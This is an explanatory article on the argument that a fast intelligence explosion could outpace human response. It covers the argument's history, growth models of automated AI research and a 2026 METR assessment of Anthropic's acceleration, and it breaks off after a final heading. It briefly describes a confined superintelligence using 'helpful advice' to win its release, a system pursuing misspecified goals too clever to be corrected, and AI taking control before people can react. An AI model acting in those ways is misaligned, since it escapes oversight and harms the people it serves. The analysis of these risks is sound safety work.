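# Why a fast intelligence explosion could affect the whole world before people can respond, and the case for building only non-harmful AI first

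## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do so much of the work of building better AI systems that years of progress happen within months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in the 1960s. Computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, AI companies have since warned that progress at that speed could change the lives of most people on Earth before anyone notices a fault, decides what to do about it and acts. If so, developers should make AI systems safe before those systems start to build their own successors, because there may be no chance to correct them later.

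### Terms

The idea of an intelligence explosion rests on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the research, where a system builds an entirely new successor instead of editing its own files, or where the gains soon dwindle. By this definition, it has already begun in a small way, since AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks and for multiplying matrices. An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop, and it has much stricter requirements.

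Two durations describe how fast the loop runs. Generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helped build. Doubling time is how long a measured quantity, such as the efficiency of AI software, takes to double. A software-only explosion would come from better algorithms and training on a fixed stock of computer chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on this case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because developers can use an improved system for further research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

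Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It may end in superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a speed-up in AI progress, whereas takeoff is defined by how much capability increases, so one can happen without the other. For example, progress might speed up tenfold and still stop well short of superintelligence.

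Non-harmful AI is AI that does not cause serious harm even when it is very capable. Proposals differ on whether to prevent harm through the system's own goals or through limits that people impose from outside. "Safety before capability" is the rule that developers should not build systems at a given level of capability until they have good reason to think those systems will be safe.

### The premises

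Different authors put the argument differently, but most versions fit the following form.

1. AI systems can improve AI systems.
2. Past some point, this loop outruns the ordinary progress that human researchers make.
3. The result reaches the whole world, wherever it began.
4. People respond more slowly than the result spreads.
5. Safety does not come by itself: a more capable system is not for that reason a safer one.

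Therefore, developers must secure safety before the process starts.

The third premise concerns a global effect, meaning a change that reaches most of the world's people or institutions. One route to it is a decisive lead, an advantage large enough for one developer, state or AI system to override all others. The fourth premise compares the speed of that effect with response time, which runs from the first sign of a problem to an action that stops or corrects it. How much time people have depends on the safety margin, which is the growth in capability between the point where a flaw can first be seen and the point where its harm cannot be undone. If this margin is two doublings of capability, the same flaw with the same warning signs leaves people a year to act when capability doubles every six months, but four weeks when it doubles every two weeks.

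All five premises are factual claims, but the evidence for the second, third and fourth has to be indirect because nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion. The conclusion is about what to do, and it does not follow from the premises alone. It also requires two assumptions. The first is that the potential harm outweighs what the world would lose by waiting, including the medical cures that Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring forward by years or decades. The second is that developers are able to wait. Most statements of the argument leave both assumptions unstated, and its proponents have disagreed about the second since the 1990s.

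### From Good to Bostrom

Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) already contained the core of the argument. Good wrote that once people have a machine that is good enough at design, they can use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" will then occur. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

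Most later accounts date his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, to 1965. In it, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is curious because the instructions for controlling the machine would come from the machine itself. It would have to be docile before anyone had those instructions, which is an early form of the idea that safety should come before capability. The passage contains the first two premises and a hint of the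 fifth, but Good gives no durations in it and does not discuss whether people could keep up.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, focused on how quickly the change could happen. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reasoned from evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try out actions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. He asked what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two, and admitted that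 he could answer only by analogy, chiefly with the rise of humankind. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

Vinge accepted the danger but doubted that anyone could follow the rule it seems to imply. He thought a ban would only ensure that someone else built the machine first. Physical confinement would fail against a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, because over years of its own time it could devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to make the machine safe would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He still thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions.

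Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its strictest form. He worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) compares self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. A reaction dies away if this factor is below one and grows if it is above one. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in an AI system. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further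 ones, a single improvement produces a chain of about 1,700 and then stops, but if it leads to 1.0006, the chain can grow without limit. A very small change in the system could therefore turn slow progress into runaway growth. The reactor also took years to build, but then ran at the speed of nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky concluded that the slow pace of AI research is a poor guide to how fast an AI would progress once it has begun to improve itself.

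The comparison shows how a threshold could exist, but not that AI has one or where it lies. Fermi could measure his pile as it grew, and he calculated that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no such precise calculation for AI, but he still thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely course.

The chapter supports the fifth premise with an example in which programmers train a system to value smiling human faces. While the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing what people want, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough to rearrange matter, it may satisfy the same criterion by making tiny pictures of smiling faces, and by then it is too clever for its makers to correct. The fault was present from the start, but no test during development would have exposed it. Yudkowsky paired this with a first-mover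 effect, in which the outcome for everyone depends on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. He concluded that the first such AI must be "Friendly", his term for a system with reliably benevolent goals. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the case for an explosion as a formal argument, so that critics could say which premise they rejected.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by length:

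- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people have almost no opportunity to deliberate.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can react, but they have little time to test different approaches or to build new institutions.
- A slow takeoff lasts decades or longer, which leaves room for ordinary politics.

Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one occurred, would probably be explosive. He treated its speed as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives reasons why recalcitrance might be very low. A single missing insight might arrive when everything else is ready, or a smart AI might quickly read the whole internet. Reading the internet is now a less plausible source of sudden gains, because developers already train their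 models on internet text, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

### Into official documents

For most of this history, it was academics, novelists and a small research institute who made the argument. By 2023 it had entered company policy. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses the risks of new models, described a system that improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. According to the framework, as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the resulting burst of capability gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The April 2025 revision kept AI self-improvement as one of the three categories of capability that OpenAI tracks. Transformer also lists the White House's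 National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU AI Act among the documents that treat AI self-improvement as a key concern.

The most prominent statement of the argument so far is a paper that Chan and 21 colleagues published on 28 September 2026. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they include the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and do not claim that an explosion will happen. But they argue that if one does, progress would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare beforehand, because once it begins "the window for action may close". Several of them work for companies that are automating AI research, which gives them knowledge of systems that outsiders cannot inspect and a stake in what governments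 do next.

### A strong version and a weak one

These authors defend different versions of the claim. In the strong version, one AI system goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours or days, and nobody outside the process can intervene. Yudkowsky held something close to this. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that an AI at a certain point in its development becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, after which the gains cascade. In the weak version, progress accelerates over months, at several developers, while people watch and try to keep up. The number of developers matters separately from the speed, and Yudkowsky later discussed the difference between local and distributed explosions in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

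The strong version of the argument, in which takeoff happens within days, requires two demanding conditions to hold at once. Training a leading model can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, so the system would have to make very large gains without a new training run. It would also need some way to turn superior thinking into power over the physical world in the same few days.

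The weak version requires only an explosion that is short by the standards of institutions, and most of Ord's reasons for concern still apply to it. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the development of capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to understand and respond. It would cause larger jumps between one released model and the next, so society could no longer learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. It would also widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind.

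The two versions also lead to different rules. If the strong version is right, the first system to cross the threshold has to be safe, because there will be no second attempt. Under the weak version, developers can still find and fix some faults along the way, so safety before capability could mean a check before each new level of capability. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly argues that AI that could take control of the world before any human can react calls for a very different approach than AI that develops gradually over many decades. The weak version falls between these cases, since people do react, but late and only with measures they can put in place within months.

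## How could AI research speed itself up, and how fast could it go?

The argument requires an intelligence explosion within days in its strong version and within months in its weak version, so it depends on how quickly AI research can speed itself up. That depends on how much each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next one, and how long each round of improvement takes. Most models of an intelligence explosion focus on the first factor. The second has received less attention, but it rules out some of the most extreme predictions.

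### Once around the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI system that can do every task in AI research. Copies of this system read past results, propose a change to how the company trains its models, write the code, test it on small models and compare the scores. Most of the ideas fail, but one halves the computation each copy needs for a day of research. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, which look for the next improvement.

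Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They call a gain like the one above an efficiency improvement. A capability improvement lets a system do something that earlier systems did badly or not at all. The two overlap because a company that learns to train models with less computation can use the computation it saves to train a larger, more capable one. "Software" here means everything apart from the chips, including the structure of the neural network, the training method, the data and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or divide work among copies.

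The developer of the first system of this kind would be able to run many copies of it as researchers, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers this would equal by dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one developer can generate in a day by the number that a day of research takes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. With a tenfold margin of error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

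To reach that number, OpenAI would have to move all the chips that serve its customers to research. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level system costs no more to run than today's systems, but the first ones may cost more. As Forethought points out, such a system might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do only the work of a few thousand people. But this handicap might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a given level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between eight months and two years, though part of the price drop comes from cheaper hardware.

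Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times as fast, because they would duplicate some of each other's work, wait for each other's results and share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency now doubles about every six months and guesses that full automation might shorten that to a month or two.

The models measure time from full automation because any task that still needs a person can hold up the rest. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Progress would still speed up before full automation, since researchers could spend all their time on the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

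### Why software can move faster than chips

AI systems could also improve the hardware they run on. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. A software-only explosion involves just the first.

Historical figures do not show that software improves faster than hardware because it is easier to improve. According to Forethought, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing about seven times, and for the graphics processors used in AI about five times between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high. The figures also count money as well as labour, which makes hardware look better in a comparison with software. Even so, research on chips seems to have been at least as productive as research on algorithms.

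Software can improve faster than hardware because it needs no factories or construction. Ord writes that replacing the current method of printing circuits, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, might take decades. Better pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, takes months, and better scaffolding can take seconds. He adds that the quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so they would probably soon stop producing gains if the model inside the scaffolding stayed the same.

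Holding the stock of chips fixed is a simplification, but it is useful for testing whether software alone would be enough for an intelligence explosion. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, which would make an explosion more likely.

### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

Each improvement in AI enlarges the AI research workforce, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, because researchers tend to discover the easy ones first. Eth and Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with a toy example that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

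If the next doubling takes six papers, three times as many as the first, two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, half again as many as the first, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. The following doubling takes a little over a month, and within eight months the number of researchers in the toy model becomes infinite. If the number of papers doubles each time, the doubling of the workforce exactly cancels the extra work, and every doubling takes equally long.

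Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is the number of times that software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each new doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, and twice as many researchers share the work. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long, which is the same as 2^(−(1 − 1/r)). Three values show what this means in practice (arithmetic):

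- With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows.
- With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long. All the doublings together, however many there are, fit into about 9 times the length of the first.
- With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long, and all of them fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first.

Software could still improve a lot if r is below one. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Forethought compares, very roughly, with the present yearly improvement from software, hardware and higher spending combined. This improvement would come when AI systems could already replace AI researchers.

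Even if r starts above one, software cannot improve forever, because r must fall towards zero near the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that these limits lie just above human ability, since humans were only the first species on Earth to become clever enough for science. They also expect that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave room for more efficient learning. These arguments make a low ceiling less likely, but they do not establish how quickly r would fall as software improves. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore use a model whose main inputs include the distance to the limits, the initial speed-up, and the diminishing returns to researchers who work in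 parallel.

### Estimates of r

Because r describes how software responds to research, no matter who does the research, it can be estimated from the work of human researchers. Forethought relies mostly on figures from Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers and got a median of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields fall on both sides of one: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how little data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

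Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgement. Gains in training multiply with gains from fine-tuning, scaffolding and faster operation, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which the efficiency data mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. However, all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2.

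The final range runs from each doubling taking twice as long as the last to each taking 0.71 times as long. Each adjustment is about as large as the difference between a clear fizzle and a clear explosion, so the estimate shows little more than that an explosion is plausible.

Chan and colleagues use a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above one. Growing computing power probably biased the estimates upward, by making researchers look more productive than they would be with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training phase, which biases them downward. The analysis measures labour by counting the people who publish in a field, which can bias the results either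 way. It also measures how efficiently models are trained, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently trained models run.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these values to estimate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI systems took over all AI research, r stayed at its estimated level, and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

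The calculation splits r into two quantities, λ divided by β. Here λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averages over the three subfields give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, each doubling of software quality multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39 = 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and assume the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The nine doublings then take 17 months in total.

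The estimate is cautious in assuming that the first doubling proceeds at today's pace, as if millions of automated researchers made no immediate difference. If the first doubling instead took one month, which is within Forethought's guess, the nine doublings would take less than four months (arithmetic).

In another way it is generous. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that λ is at most one in the growth model behind the equation, by the economist Charles Jones, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. Chan and colleagues list this duplication among the things that could slow an explosion. If λ is set to one and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is one and β stays at 1.01, progress does not accelerate at all (arithmetic). These are not proper estimates,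 because refitting the data with λ fixed at one would give a new value for β, but they show how much the result depends on λ, which is easy to overlook.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplify by leaving out shortages of computing power and data, and by assuming that a more capable system counts as proportionally more researchers. Economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates considered here.

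### How long each round takes

All of these calculations treat improvement as continuous, as if the researchers got better at the same moment as the software. In reality there is a delay, which Ord compares with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but the steps in AI may last months.

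Ord's equation for continuous growth has an exponent, here called p, that measures how the speed of improvement rises with the level software has already reached. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is different from Eth and Davidson's r. In their model, p works out to 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 corresponds to a p of 1.5, and the two are equal only at 1. In the continuous equation, capability reaches infinity in a finite time if p is above 1, but Ord shows that this result depends on assuming no delay.

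Suppose the loop runs in steps, each adding a finite amount of capability. Ord proves that capability can then grow without limit in finite time only if the generation times, meaning the lengths of the steps, have a finite sum and capability keeps rising past every level. Generation times of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, so infinitely many steps fit within that year. Generation times of one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. When the sum is finite, adding the same small amount at each step is enough. No gain per step is large enough if generation time stays fixed, however quickly the gains grow.

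A falling doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If every round takes three months but each brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but the measure never reaches infinity if the pattern continues.

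Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to Fermi's reactor. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, just above the threshold for sustained growth, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. That would be just over a second if each generation lasted a thousandth of a second, and about two minutes if each lasted a tenth of a second. If each generation lasted three months, like a long training run, doubling would take 289 years. A process above the threshold keeps growing, but its speed depends on how far above the threshold it is and how long each generation lasts. A loop that only just sustains itself is therefore explosive only if its rounds are very short.

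### What a floor would do

The training run, which takes three months or more, is the most obvious candidate for a lower limit on generation time. Forethought argues that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a run takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold, they can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. Three such rounds would shorten a two-month run to about two days. But a 30-fold gain is nearly five doublings, which would take about two and a half years at one doubling every six months, or five months at one a month. Developers could also improve a finished model through fine-tuning and scaffolding, without a new run.

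Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects progress to speed up while AI systems take over the work and the rounds get shorter, and then to settle into a fast but steady exponential when the rounds reach their minimum length. Later it would level off as the systems approached some limit on capability. The steady exponential assumes that each round improves the system by the same proportion. If that proportion keeps growing, progress stays faster than exponential even after the rounds stop getting shorter.

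The table gives an idea of how much a three-month floor would matter by putting Eth and Davidson's r into Ord's steps (arithmetic). In each quarter, the AI researchers are the ones the last training run produced, and none of their discoveries are used until the next run. The starting pace is set so that software's first doubling would take a month if there were no delay.

| r | Software after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months | Without the delay |
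|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 times as good | 6.4 | 12 | 21 | 46 after 12 months |
| 1.2 | 3.2 | 12 | 53 | 290 | no limit by 9.2 months |
| 2 | 3.5 | 25 | 720 | 430,000 | no limit by 3.4 months |

In the first three months r hardly matters, because no improved system has joined the research yet. With r at 1.2, growth then speeds up gradually, from a factor of 3.2 in the first quarter to 5.6 in the last. The year's total is about eight doublings, compared with fewer than three at today's pace. With r at 2, the floor only delays the explosion, and the last quarter alone brings a 600-fold improvement. In both cases people would have at most four chances a year to examine a new system before it joined the research, and the jump in capability would be larger each time.

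A minimum length for training runs also makes the tenfold speed-up harder to believe. At ten times today's pace, software doubles almost seven times in three months. If each generation needed a three-month training run, every new system would have to use software about 100 times as good as its predecessor's, compared with about 1.6 times at today's pace. The AI researchers would have to find those improvements without help from better systems in between. Chan and colleagues mention long training runs as a possible obstacle and say there is no direct evidence on how much they would matter.

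### Which speeds are plausible

The models give little support to an intelligence explosion that finishes within days. In Eth and Davidson's model, the total time is a fixed multiple of the time the first doubling takes. Even if improvements never became harder to find, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so all of them together would take twice as long as the first. To finish in a week with r at 2, the first doubling would have to take about two days. Since doubling now takes six months, progress would have to become about 90 times faster at the moment of full automation, before the feedback loop had contributed anything (arithmetic). Forethought guesses that the first doubling would take a month or two, which is a speed-up of three to six times. A takeoff in days would need some other mechanism, such as a single discovery that is worth many doublings and works without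 retraining.

A large acceleration over one to three years is well within what the models allow. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a tenfold speed-up takes about 14 months with r = 2 and about three years with r = 1.2 (calculated with λ = 1 and no floor). If full automation brings an immediate jump in speed, those times shrink to months. If r is below one, progress is fastest at first and then slows, though the first year could still bring at least as much change as a year does now. Current estimates of r do not settle which of these would happen.

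An explosion in the sense that matters for policy can happen even if r is above one only briefly and growth has a limit. Ord points out that if AI systems made research ten times as fast, and the speed then stayed the same, the world would go through a decade of AI progress every year.

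## What evidence is there that AI is already speeding up AI research, and what could stop it?

The most detailed outside evidence is an assessment of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal records for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference. This supports the argument's first premise, that AI systems can improve AI systems, but it is weaker evidence for the second, that this process will lead to faster progress than human researchers make.

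### What METR measured

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees, according to the list Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

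The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Without them, the record could show only a single jump when Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. Todd made this point in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adding that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not sustain. The newer models make a lasting change more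 plausible. But according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord still thinks that the larger training run behind Mythos brought a one-off gain, and that the scores otherwise rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less closely tuned to the tests. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data,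 expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

METR's judgement is less precise than the benchmark figure. It would not be surprised if the true speed-up were a factor of 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on its team agreed on a doubling. METR also acknowledges, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as a coding problem with a known solution, and AI may have improved less at open-ended work. Tests can also miss real progress. AI systems' scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster, even though these systems now help to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

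### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause Anthropic's pace of progress to double. Anthropic was already adding computing power before October 2025 and has continued since, but steady growth cannot by itself explain why progress sped up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI would be adding 80% of the old pace and other causes 20%. This estimate is subjective, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor. A new training method can also raise the pace without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April, and attributed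 it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

One reason to credit AI is that progress at Anthropic sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these cannot explain why it has lasted. Researchers also gave a plausible account of how AI speeds up their work. They used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now they ask Claude to try many ideas and keep the promising ones.

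The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the case for the 80% estimate. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial interest in how outsiders judged its progress. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That partly answers Ord's objection, but it also means outsiders have to trust METR on the most important evidence.

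### Why the published figures differ

Anthropic has published several lower estimates of the speed-up. Its August 2026 risk report put the figure below two. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two, but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

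In September, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. The equivalent report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different sets of models at a time when each new model raised the figure.

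The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at 2. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. She quotes a share-offering document in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold,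 based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's own analysis.

Other figures measure how much work AI does, which is different from how fast AI improves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If Claude had finished that 26% instantly and people had done everything else at their old speed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from help with the remaining 74%. This fits employees' reports to METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

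Code output is easier to measure than research progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's figure that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, all of his economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption that each line is as useful as before is also a strong one, because an AI system may write longer programs for the same task.

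Staff estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls, employees said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into them, and someone who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about self-reported gains.

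OpenAI's figures describe what its systems can do more than how fast the company works. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. His claim does not contradict METR, since a company can speed up through AI assistance before its models get much better at doing research alone, but it is a reason not to assume that every large developer has doubled its pace.

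### Why a doubled pace is not yet a loop

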